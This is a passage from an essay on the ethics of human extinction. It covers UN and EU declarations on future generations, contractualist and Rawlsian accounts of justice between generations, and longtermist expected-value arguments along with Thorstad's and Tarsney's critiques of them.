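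The duty is weak, though. The 1997 declaration is no more binding than its successor, and article 3 says only that present generations "should strive" to fulfil the duty, whereas article 1 says they "have the responsibility" to safeguard the needs and interests of present and future generations. The reference to dignity would also rule out forcing anyone to have children. Article 3 also forbids undermining the nature and form of human life. This clause was probably aimed at genetic engineering, since UNESCO adopted a declaration on the human genome at the same conference. It is hard to reconcile with the wider definition of extinction that Greaves considers, under which humanity might not count as extinct if artificial minds replaced us.

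In their common principles on future generations, United Nations agencies (2023) cited the 1997 text as part of the UN's long history of concern for the subject. The 2024 declaration does not cite it, although its preamble refers to the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Both the 1997 and 2024 texts use the phrase "needs and interests", but only the earlier one mentions the perpetuation of humankind.

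### Rights, shares or totals

The 2024 Declaration draws on all three ways of thinking about extinction, but very unevenly. The table sorts the Declaration's paragraphs by the idea each seems to rely on most, though some could go in more than one row.

| Main idea | Paragraphs | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlements | 2, 7, 9, 13, 16, 23 | Human rights for all, freedom from discrimination, Indigenous rights, the right to health |
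| Fair shares | 3–6, 8, 12, 14, 15, 17–20, 22, 25, 27 | Poverty, inequality, the environment, technology, heritage, education, the costs of disasters |
| Total well-being | 26, loosely | Measures of progress beyond gross domestic product |
| None in particular | 1, 10, 11, 21, 24, 28–32 | Peace, migration, planning, institutions |

The fair shares group is the largest and contains most of what the Declaration offers future people in particular. Paragraph 3, for example, calls on states to ensure that future generations have the opportunity to thrive, "including by eliminating the intergenerational transmission of poverty and hunger, inequality and injustice". The concern is that some people will start life with less than others because of what earlier generations did or failed to do. Paragraph 15 treats cultural heritage as something to preserve, and paragraph 22 does the same for knowledge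 and skills.

The paragraphs on rights assign them either to living people or to "all", without mentioning people yet to be born. The clearest example is paragraph 23, on health, in which states promise to protect a right and to promote well-being for present and future generations, but do not say that future generations hold the right.

The Declaration barely addresses total well-being. In paragraph 26, states encourage measures of progress that "complement and go beyond" gross domestic product. Such measures could track how well a country's people live, but the paragraph does not call for adding up well-being across the centuries or counting the people who might exist. Someone concerned with total well-being would first want to know how likely each global shock is to end humanity, but even paragraph 27, on preparing for such shocks, ends with a point about distribution, that the poorest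 must not bear disproportionate costs.

### What has happened since 2024

States made two institutional promises in the Declaration's last paragraph, both weaker than options in earlier drafts. The second revision included an option to request that the Secretary-General appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations. In the final text, states only "take note" of his proposal to appoint one. They also replaced the options for regular reviews with a single high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

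The UN has not yet appointed the envoy. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, recalls that shortly after the summit a senior UN official promised an appointment "in the coming weeks". UN staff finished the job description and a budget by July 2025. But Adam Day of the United Nations University, in *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* (2025), reports that the member states' budget committee had rejected the post in June, and that the proposed 2026 budget left it out. The UN was then seeking cuts of about 20%, largely because the United States had withdrawn funding. The UN's progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's reforms and finances.

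The lack of an envoy may matter more for extinction than for the rest of the Declaration. Schools and health ministries already work on the pledges on education and health, but no comparable UN office represents people centuries away. Day suggests that an envoy could have organised the UN's reform around the largest risks facing humanity for generations to come. That would have made extinction part of the UN's daily work, even though states left it out of the text. An envoy without money or formal powers might still have achieved little.

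Quieter work continues. The UN is setting up a network of staff across its agencies to promote long-term thinking, according to its page on *Paragraph 31*. Jamaica and the Netherlands have gathered a group of supportive governments, and the President of the General Assembly held an informal meeting on the Pact in July 2026. Tilbury describes progress as decidedly mixed.

The European Union has moved faster. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) set out a "new intergenerational contract", partly to follow up the Declaration. The Commission wants benefits and responsibilities "shared fairly across age groups". It promises an index of fairness between generations, continued checks on how new policies affect young people, and a progress report in early 2028, in time for the UN meeting. The strategy discusses housing, pensions, public debt, inheritance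 and skills at length. It also mentions people not yet born, describing them as unable to vote or speak for themselves although their opportunities depend on today's choices.

The European Commission's strategy does not mention extinction. Its main figure for the consequences of government inaction is a loss from climate change of between 7% and a double-digit percentage of the EU's gross domestic product by the end of the century. *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026), by the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, describes the strategy as the Commission's first dedicated framework on the "fair distribution of opportunities and burdens across generations". This description is about fair shares rather than rights, although the foundation advocates for the rights of future generations.

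## Justice between generations

Governments that promise to share benefits and burdens fairly between generations are using an idea that philosophers have studied closely since John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. The idea is hard to apply to extinction. Finneron-Burns (2015) writes in *What We Owe to Future People* that the end of humanity might be bad but could not be an injustice, because there would be no one to whom it was unjust. That is plausible for people who are never born, but much less so for those alive when humanity ends. The most promising arguments about justice and extinction start from the people in that last generation.

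### What there is to share

Theorists of justice between generations must decide what people should share and in what pattern. The candidates include natural resources, money, working institutions and opportunities for well-being, along with burdens such as public debt and the cost of cutting emissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* makes a case for basic needs, because a person without food will suffer in any century, while nobody can predict what people in 2300 will prefer and money is an unreliable guide to how well anyone lives.

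Egalitarians object when some people have less than others, and sufficientarians object when anyone has less than enough. Neither objection applies to a future with no people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a sufficiency theory based on rights may give no reason to prefer a future of people living far above the threshold to an empty one. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, also care how many people benefit. They could therefore object to an empty future, but only if coming into existence counts as a benefit. Finneron-Burns notes that one could even treat life itself as a good to distribute.

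Most theorists do not address this question because they assume that later generations will exist. Olsaretti observes that theorists of egalitarian justice generally take as given the creation and size of the group they are writing about. In *Human rights and climate risks for future generations*, Herrler (2022) argues for duties to future people partly from the explicit premise that holders of human rights will live on Earth in the future. He considers whether existential risks undermine this premise, and replies that they threaten the conditions in which future people could exercise their rights, not their status as right-holders. This reply works if people are living on a hotter planet, but not if nobody is born, because then there is no one whose conditions could be better or worse.

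A theory that assumes later generations will exist may be of no use when their existence is at stake, though the assumption is harmless in a debate about pensions or groundwater. Rawls's theory is a good test of this.

### Rawls's savings principle

Rawls asks us to imagine people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. Since any of them might turn out to be poor, they have a selfish reason to choose rules that are fair to the poor. When they consider saving for the future, they know that they all belong to the same generation but not which one, so they might live in a poor early society or a rich late one.

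The choosers cannot change whether earlier generations saved, so if the choosers care only about themselves, they will save nothing. In 1971 Rawls solved this problem by assuming that they care about their descendants. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he dropped this assumption and instead required them to choose the principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Pontin, in *The Role of ‘Previous Generations’ in the Just Savings Principle*, considers this an improvement because previous generations have a more tangible existence and identity than future ones.

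Paden's *Rawls's Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice* describes what generations save under the principle as real capital for establishing and preserving just institutions. Rawls thinks of the principle as a schedule setting the fraction of output a society should save at each level of wealth, though he never fills in the figures. In an invented example, a society needs capital worth 100 to keep its courts, schools and elections fair. A generation that inherits 60 might have to leave 70, and its richer successors might have to leave 85. Once the total reaches 100 and just institutions are secure, justice requires each generation only to maintain those institutions and leave roughly what it received. Rawls wanted to avoid requiring great sacrifices from poor people for the sake of much richer descendants, as a theory that simply adds up well-being may do.

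Suppose a generation inherits 100 and nobody in it has children, as in case C. It has no successors to save for, but it would still need much of the capital itself, because sixty years later everyone would be over sixty, with no younger people to grow food or staff hospitals. It could spend the rest without breaking the savings principle. Its parents would have had the normal duties, since they did have successors.

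Rawls's principle also does not forbid a generation from making itself the last. The choosers already know that they exist, so none of them needs protection against never being born. They would want protection against being killed in a nuclear war, but ordinary rules against killing provide that. A duty to preserve just institutions does not seem to include a duty to have successors, even though institutions cannot outlast the people who run them. We want fair courts because unfair ones harm people, so a world without people would not need them.

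Another option is to change the thought experiment so that the choosers do not know whether they will ever exist. They would then have a reason to favour rules under which more people are born. But it is hard to make sense of someone waiting to find out whether she exists, because she must already exist in order to wait. Finneron-Burns concludes that no plausible way of selecting the choosers can deal with future people, so she turns to a different kind of contract theory.

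### Meeting needs now and later

In 1987, a United Nations commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland set out the sustainability standard, which is to meet present needs without compromising later ones. This standard involves no imaginary choosers. *The Legal Relationship between Present and Future Generations* (Bustami, 2022) treats fairness between generations as one component of sustainable development, alongside fairness among people alive at the same time.

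Taken literally, the standard places no limits on a last generation. People who never exist have no needs, so nobody can compromise their ability to meet them. A more sensible reading is that each generation must leave a planet on which later people could meet their needs if they existed. A war that ruined the soil and the climate would then breach the standard even if it left no survivors. But a virus that killed only humans might leave the forests and rivers in better condition than they are in today, and so might case C. The standard protects the Earth's capacity to support people but doesn't require that anyone be alive to use it.

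### Finneron-Burns's four reasons

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) gives the most direct treatment of extinction in this literature. She relies on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. A person's grounds for rejecting a principle must concern how it would affect somebody. Contractualists compare objections one at a time, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one serious one.

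Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- **It would prevent millions of people from being born.** A contractualist has to ask who could object on this ground. If extinction happens, these people never exist, so none of them is in a position to reject anything. Someone born onto a poisoned planet can object, because that person exists and has to live there.
- **Rational life and civilisation would end.** A universe without science, music or anyone able to reason may well be a poorer one. But that is a complaint about the universe, and Scanlon does not accept such impersonal reasons as grounds for rejecting a principle. A composer who is miserable because nobody will hear her work does have a personal complaint, but it is about her misery.
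- **Existing people would suffer pain or death.** Anyone can reasonably reject a principle that allows others to kill them. This remains true if the death is painless, since it still takes away years that the person wanted and had made plans for.
- **Existing people would suffer psychological trauma.** People who knew they were the last might despair, grieve for the children they could not have or, as Scheffler suggests, lose their reasons for doing much of what they now do.

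She argues that a contractualist can count only the pain, death and psychological trauma as reasons against extinction. If so, the wrongness of extinction depends entirely on how it comes about. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be wrong for the same reasons as any other mass killing. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, it is hard to see who could object.

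This also affects how much living people must give up to keep humanity going. In her later work on the meaning of "humanity", Finneron-Burns points out that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans. If climate change could end the species, preventing it might require cutting consumption so much that living people suffered. She is unsure whether the value of humanity could ever outweigh that suffering. On the contractualist view, people who would never be born have no complaint to weigh against the suffering, but those who would die or live in fear do.

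In the same work she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and she thinks efforts to reduce existential risk should preserve all of these. She would not count it as survival if conscious machines replaced us and carried on our science and art. This is consistent with her earlier rejection of the loss of civilisation as a reason, because a loss can be bad without wronging anybody. Her thesis already allowed that there might be moral grounds, separate from justice, for rejecting principles that would end the species.

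Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, broadly agree with Finneron-Burns about harm to the living. They object that nothing in contractualism itself prevents its supporters from giving weight to the interests of merely possible people, so she needs a separate argument to exclude those interests. This seems logically right, because Scanlon's formula leaves open who can reject principles. But their opponents could fairly ask for an argument in return. If possible people can reject principles, then a couple who use contraception must justify their choice to every child they might have had. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns also argues that Beard and Kaczmarek's claim that we owe humanity's survival to past people depends on an unsupported assumption about the benefits of existing.

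### Generations that overlap

Adults and children live at the same time, though philosophers often write as if each generation were gone before the next arrived. Some theorists use this overlap to derive duties concerning the distant future from duties to people already alive. Under indirect reciprocity, each generation owes its children something in return for what it received from its parents. A generation without children would have nobody to owe this to. Other versions depend less on this. The philosopher Steve Vanderheiden has argued that we owe it to our own children to conserve natural resources, and Joseph Mazor that living adults owe this to one another.

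*The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations* (Gheaus 2016) gives the version that bears most directly on extinction. Gheaus starts from the claim that every child has a right to adequate life prospects. For children who could one day be adequate parents, these include the chance to raise children. She takes this from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who argue that most people cannot flourish fully without an intimate relationship with a child who depends on them. The right is only to rear a child, so adopting one satisfies it.

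Gheaus argues that raising a child justly requires giving that child adequate prospects, including the chance to raise children. The same applies to those children, and so on without end. Gheaus concludes that adults owe the children now alive a world that can support people indefinitely.

If today's adults leave enough for their children and grandchildren but not for their great-grandchildren, their children will have to choose between staying childless and having children who face a still worse choice, between childlessness and raising a family in deprivation. Gheaus compares this to Mary taking Ann on a surprise trip to a place with only enough water for the people already there. Ann can go thirsty or take water from others. Mary has wronged Ann by putting her in that position, which Mary could easily have avoided.

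An advantage of Gheaus's argument is that the duty concerns future generations but is owed to living children. Gheaus therefore does not need to show that unborn people have rights, or that we can wrong people who would not have existed if we had acted differently.

Gheaus's argument is less persuasive over long periods. Ann's predicament is immediate, but if resources will run out in fifty generations, today's children can have children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren who all live well. To show that today's children cannot be parents without acting unjustly, Gheaus has to treat passing on a distant dilemma as nearly as bad as facing one. She makes some allowance for this by accepting that, if justice requires only that everyone has enough, today's adults fail in their duty only if the world could not support people indefinitely even after later generations had tried to make up the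 shortfall. Axel Gosseries, who had proposed a similar chain of duties, has debated the argument with her and Tim Meijers.

On Gheaus's account, we also have a duty to keep humanity's survival possible, which is weaker than a duty to ensure it. She argues that we may not use up everything and then stop having children, because some children already exist and are too young to give up their right to become parents. If they all grew up and freely decided against parenthood, nobody would have wronged them. The duty also lapses if it becomes clear that a natural catastrophe will allow only a limited number of generations. In a shorter essay, Gheaus imagines a world without childhood and accepts that a generation there could consume everything, and so end human life, without breaching any obligation of justice.

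For readers who doubt that raising children is so important, Gheaus offers a substitute premise, based on Scheffler's work, that nobody can have an adequate life without another generation to follow. This would support a stronger duty. But if I can't live an adequate life unless somebody has children, I seem to have a claim against everyone else that somebody does, which is hard to reconcile with each person's freedom to refuse. The original argument raises the opposite worry, about limits on births. If the population reached the largest number that the Earth could support, Gheaus would have governments regulate procreation to keep births from exceeding the replacement rate.

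### Risks that a few people impose on everyone

People alive today have a simpler complaint, which doesn't depend on whether anyone comes after them. Suppose a private company runs the virus laboratory, which has a one in ten thousand chance each year of killing everybody. Its shareholders collect the profits, while everyone else shares the risk without having been asked.

Traffic is about as dangerous to each person as the laboratory, but most people exposed to traffic benefit from it because they travel or get their food by road, while most people the laboratory endangers get nothing in return. They can object that the risks and benefits are shared unfairly, and this objection is as valid as one about unfair wages or taxes. Herrler calls it "extremely questionable" to impose existential risks on others. He adds that only decision-makers in certain states can start a nuclear war, whereas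 many people contribute to climate change. The objection is therefore strongest when a small group creates the danger and the victims played no part in it.

Imposing a risk cannot always require the consent of everyone exposed to it. Otherwise planes could not fly over houses, and one person could veto any activity that put them at risk. A contractualist would instead compare what each person stands to lose with what others stand to gain. A shareholder's dividend does not justify endangering a stranger's life. But if the laboratory were developing a vaccine that reduced everyone's risk of death by more than the leak increased it, most people would have much less reason to object. A public vote might then reasonably replace individual consent, though voters in one country can hardly consent on behalf of people in another.

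The odds of catastrophe are often unknown. Herrler describes an earlier argument by McKinnon that when we cannot assign probabilities to climate catastrophe, we should take precautions, because the worst result of not taking them is worse than the worst result of taking them, and because gambling would not treat present and future people as equals. In more recent work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, McKinnon argues that anyone who creates or speeds up a mechanism that could cause extinction undermines human security, even if extinction never happens. This is a helpful addition because it identifies a wrong in the present. Similarly, a man whose neighbour stores explosives against their shared wall has a grievance before anything explodes.

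However, for a contractualist who compares individuals one by one, the complaint does not grow with the number of people at risk. Suppose a second laboratory exposes only a village of 800 people to the same one in ten thousand chance of death. Each villager's complaint is as strong as that of each person threatened by the first laboratory. Both laboratories are unjust, but this view gives no special reason to close the first one sooner. Someone who counts expected deaths would consider the first laboratory ten million times worse, even without counting later generations.

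### Cases A, B and C

These theories imply the following verdicts on the three cases, assuming that humans cause the catastrophes in A and B and that everyone in C chooses freely.

| Theory | Case A: 99% die and the survivors recover | Case B: everyone dies | Case C: no one has children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's savings principle | Survivors must save until just institutions are secure again | No one remains to save or to save for | The last generation owes no savings |
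| Sustainability standard | A breach if later people cannot meet their needs | A breach only if the Earth could no longer support people | No breach |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Wrong because of the deaths and trauma | Wrong for the same reasons | Not wrong if nobody suffers as a result |
| Gheaus's right to parent | Wrongs children who lose the chance to raise a family | Wrongs every child alive | Wrongs no one who had a real chance to be a parent |
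| Complaint about imposed risk | Unjust if a few people took the risk for their own gain | Unjust for the same reason | No complaint |

None of these theories reproduces the enormous gap that Parfit saw between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Before the catastrophe, each person faces a 99% chance of death in the first case and certain death in the second, so their complaint is only slightly stronger in the second.

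The theorists disagree more about the reasons for these verdicts. Gheaus bases the whole argument on the overlap between the lives of adults and children, while Finneron-Burns holds that overlap makes no difference to what we owe people. If our overconsumption forced people in the year 3000 to stop having children, Gheaus would say that we had wronged today's children, while for Finneron-Burns any complaint would belong to the people living then.

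There is also disagreement about whether every duty must correspond to someone's right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further duty, owed to present and past people, not to wilfully destroy inherited goods or the practices that make long-term projects possible. Like the responsibility in UNESCO's 1997 declaration, it gives future people no right to exist. A generation that set out to end humanity would violate this duty. It is much harder to say whether couples who each preferred not to have children would also violate it, since none of them would have wilfully destroyed anything.

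## Longtermist welfare accounting

Unlike contractualists, people who judge outcomes by adding up well-being care how many people a catastrophe affects. They can easily explain the gap Parfit saw between killing 99% of people (case A) and killing everyone (case B). The gap is the well-being of everyone who would have lived afterwards.

Longtermists' best-known argument starts from the claims that the future could contain vastly more people than the present and that those people's lives count as much as ours. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley make the second claim in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, where they deny that an event's moral importance depends on when it happens. Longtermists conclude that anything that makes extinction even slightly less likely has enormous expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability.

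### How many people there could be

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, it could hold 10²³ people. If minds could run on computers, it could support about 10³⁸ lives every century. On these figures, each second of delay in settling space loses at least ten trillion possible lives.

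Bostrom concluded that developing technology safely matters much more than developing it quickly, although the losses from delay might seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few million years would lose only a small part of their potential value, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

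A decade later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) included a much more cautious estimate, without space travel or digital minds. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for about a century, there would be 10¹⁶ lives. On that estimate, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom proposed that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

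The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. David Thorstad, a critic of these arguments, quotes that figure in *High risk, low reward*. Mogensen quotes Ord as saying that the stakes are so high because humanity's potential is "so vast and glorious", and observes that glory is an ideal of excellence rather than well-being. Ord therefore also appeals to readers who care more about great achievements than about total happiness.

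The most systematic version of the argument comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*. They defend the view that impact on the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century away, is the most important feature of our actions today. They consider six scenarios:

| Scenario | Duration | Lives per century | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1 million years | 10 billion | 10¹⁴ |
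| Earth, with digital minds | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 1 billion years | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The first row assumes that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same figure of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) by instead assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century.

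The largest scenarios dominate any average. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans adds 10³² lives to the expected total, which makes the first two rows negligible. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They also test their argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ so it does not depend entirely on speculation about space and computers.

They use "human" for any descendants of ours with comparable moral status, including digital ones. Most of the lives in the table could therefore still be lived even if *Homo sapiens* went extinct.

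### What a small cut in risk is worth

Suppose a government programme reduces the chance of extinction this century by one in a million, for example from 20% to 19.9999%. The programme saves about 8,200 lives on average if only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, and about 100 million if 10¹⁴ future lives count as well.

"Saves" is slightly misleading for the second figure. The programme would rescue the 8,200 people in the first figure from an early death, but nearly all of the 100 million in the second would exist only because of it. On the total view, a new life adds as much value as an equally good rescued life, so both benefits go into the same sum.

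Greaves and MacAskill compare such benefits with those of giving out insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent malaria and save a life for about $4,000. That is 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate the following results for $100 spent on reducing risks to humanity:

| Spending | If 10¹⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 lives | 0.3 | 300,000 |
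| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 lives | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 lives | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If humanity stays on Earth, asteroid detection does far worse than bednets and pandemic spending does slightly worse. Only AI safety does better, and its estimate has the least evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard data. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Their argument also depends on the work being neglected, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would hold in a world that already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

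These are claims about which outcomes are better, and a person could accept them without feeling obliged to act. Greaves and MacAskill argue that an obligation follows when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and nobody has to violate a serious moral constraint. Choosing between charities usually meets these conditions. Greaves and MacAskill do not think the argument would justify atrocities, partly because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term benefit.

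The scope of the argument is still disputed. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), whose editors include Greaves and Thorstad, collects work by supporters and critics. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version, on which a few projects, such as reducing extinction risk, are extremely valuable at present. Many longtermists hold a more expansive version, on which far-future effects should guide nearly all our choices, both now and after others have invested heavily. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which version is more plausible.

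### If the danger never passes

The figure of 100 million lives is based on the assumption that 10¹⁴ lives will follow if humanity survives this century. But later centuries will have dangers too. *High risk, low reward* examines this problem with a simple model that Thorstad credits to Ord.

Suppose each century of human life has the same value, *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of this century is then *v*(1 − *r*), that of the next is *v*(1 − *r*)², and so on, and the total is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The expected value of the entire future is therefore 4*v* if the risk is 20% per century and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.

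Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, because we gain this century and the expected value of all those after it. Multiplying the two gives:

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The value of reducing this century's extinction risk by a given proportion does not depend on the initial level of risk, *r*. When *r* is higher, there is more danger to remove but less future to protect, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one century.

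The government programme cut the risk by one in a million in absolute terms, which is one 200,000th of a 20% risk. If a century contains ten billion lives, the programme is worth about 50,000 lives. This is six times the figure for people now alive, but one two-thousandth of 100 million.

Longtermists who think extinction is likely face a problem, because a high risk of extinction shortens the expected future and so reduces the value of protecting it. That value can still be large if the danger is temporary. Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls this possibility the "time of perils". On this view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to control that power, and it will be much safer if it survives long enough to learn.

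Thorstad's formula gives the following values, in lives, for the one-in-a-million cut. The risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period, then falls permanently to the level on the left.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 810,000 | 180,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 8 million | 1.4 million | 50,000 |
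| 0.01% | 100 million | 80 million | 13 million | 52,000 |

The full 100 million applies only if the danger ends with this century and the risk then falls two-thousandfold, to one in 10,000 per century. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, what happens afterwards hardly matters, because humanity will almost certainly be extinct by then.

Mogensen reports Ord's argument that the present level of risk is unsustainable, so one way or another it is unlikely to last more than a few centuries. That is persuasive, but it could end in extinction. Ord also hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that Ord gives few details of how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. India and China each contain over 15% of the world's people, so uniting the world would increase the number of people each of those governments protects by less than sevenfold.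 That might make them take extinction more seriously, but hardly enough to cut the risk by a factor of thousands.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a well-run society will spend more on safety. In his model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas longtermists mainly fear new technology, and that safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Thorstad leaves aside the idea that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks. This is a significant gap, since some longtermists hope AI will do so.

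Longtermists can also reply without showing that the danger will pass. Future risk is uncertain, and expected value takes every possibility into account. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, but gives the best case in the table a 1% chance. The programme is then worth about a million lives, twenty times the constant-risk figure, and almost all of that value comes from the 1% chance. The constant-risk model therefore does not refute the longtermist argument, but it shows how much the argument can depend on a small chance of a very long future.

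### Other problems with the estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives depends on a tiny improvement in humanity's chance of lasting a billion years, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. People alive today have some influence over the next few centuries, but it is hard to see how they could control risks millions of years away.

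Thorstad also criticises a widely cited biosecurity study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which Greaves and MacAskill use for their pandemic estimate. In one of the study's models, a $250 billion programme costs between $18 and $50 for each year of human life gained. That calculation leaves out every other threat to humanity and assumes that the programme reduces biological risk in all future centuries. If the total risk is 20% per century and the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost per year of life rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

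Longtermists usually estimate future population from how many people a planet could support, whereas demographers ask how many children people are likely to have. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future lives, the one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is worth 30,000 lives rather than 100 million. Fertility could recover, perhaps if groups with large families become a larger share of the population. Thorstad doubts this, because birth rates are falling in those groups too and children do not always share their parents' preferences. Still, nobody can confidently predict family size a thousand years from now, and a small chance of recovery would again account for most of the expected number of future lives.

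### Predicting the far future

Even if the future is enormous, it may be impossible to know how to improve it. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to help later generations by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. They probably would not have thought to help bring about the scientific revolution. People today may be just as mistaken about what will matter.

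Greaves and MacAskill reply that some effects are easier to predict because they last. Most changes fade as other events overtake them, but extinction is permanent, since humans are extremely unlikely to evolve a second time. Someone who prevents it needs to know only that there will probably be people in the year 5000 and that their lives will probably be worth living, not what those people will value. The assumption that their lives will be worth living is much less secure than the assumption that they will exist.

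In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) tests how much this problem of prediction matters by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. One reliably gains 10,000 years of healthy life in the near future, while the other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Later events can cancel the second benefit. For example, the project might prevent extinction in 2500, but something else might kill everyone in 3500. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

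In Thorstad's steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth. In his other model, it begins to settle space after a thousand years and spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, because they fill an expanding sphere. According to Thorstad, the long-term project is the better choice in this model if the risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. He thinks settlers would take about a thousand years to develop each new planet before moving on. With that delay included, the risk must be below about 0.145% per century, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's estimate of one in six for this century.

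Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong if we simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. But Tarsney also finds that, on some plausible views of the world, long-term projects beat short-term ones mainly because of those probabilities.

### Betting on very small chances

Critics call it fanatical to give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Most people would think it at least permissible to save the thousand.

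A better rule is surprisingly difficult to find. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that starts with a certain but modest benefit. We then make the benefit slightly less likely and much larger, and repeat this many times. Each trade looks worthwhile, but together they lead to the gamble that seemed fanatical. To avoid it, we must refuse at least one trade however large the extra benefit and however small the extra risk, which seems far too timid.

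Greaves and MacAskill also deny that society would be acting on such tiny chances. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear seatbelts to reduce smaller risks, such as the one in a million chance of dying on a 500-mile drive. A person who gave $10,000 would have only about a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, and they are less sure about this case. They regard fanaticism as one of the weakest points in their argument, along with the uncertain cost estimates and our ignorance of long-term effects.

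The seatbelt comparison answers only part of the objection. It shows that a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe is large enough to take seriously. But most of the benefit of preventing one may depend on a small chance that humanity goes on to fill the galaxy. Someone who refuses to gamble on that chance can still support the spending, but has to justify it by the benefit to a much smaller future population.

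### Discounting

The longtermist argument also requires well-being to count equally whenever it occurs, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate on future well-being would defeat it. The table shows the effect of a constant annual rate on a life 500 years from now. The last column shows the effect on the earlier one-in-a-million cut, assuming 10¹⁴ future lives spread evenly over a million years.

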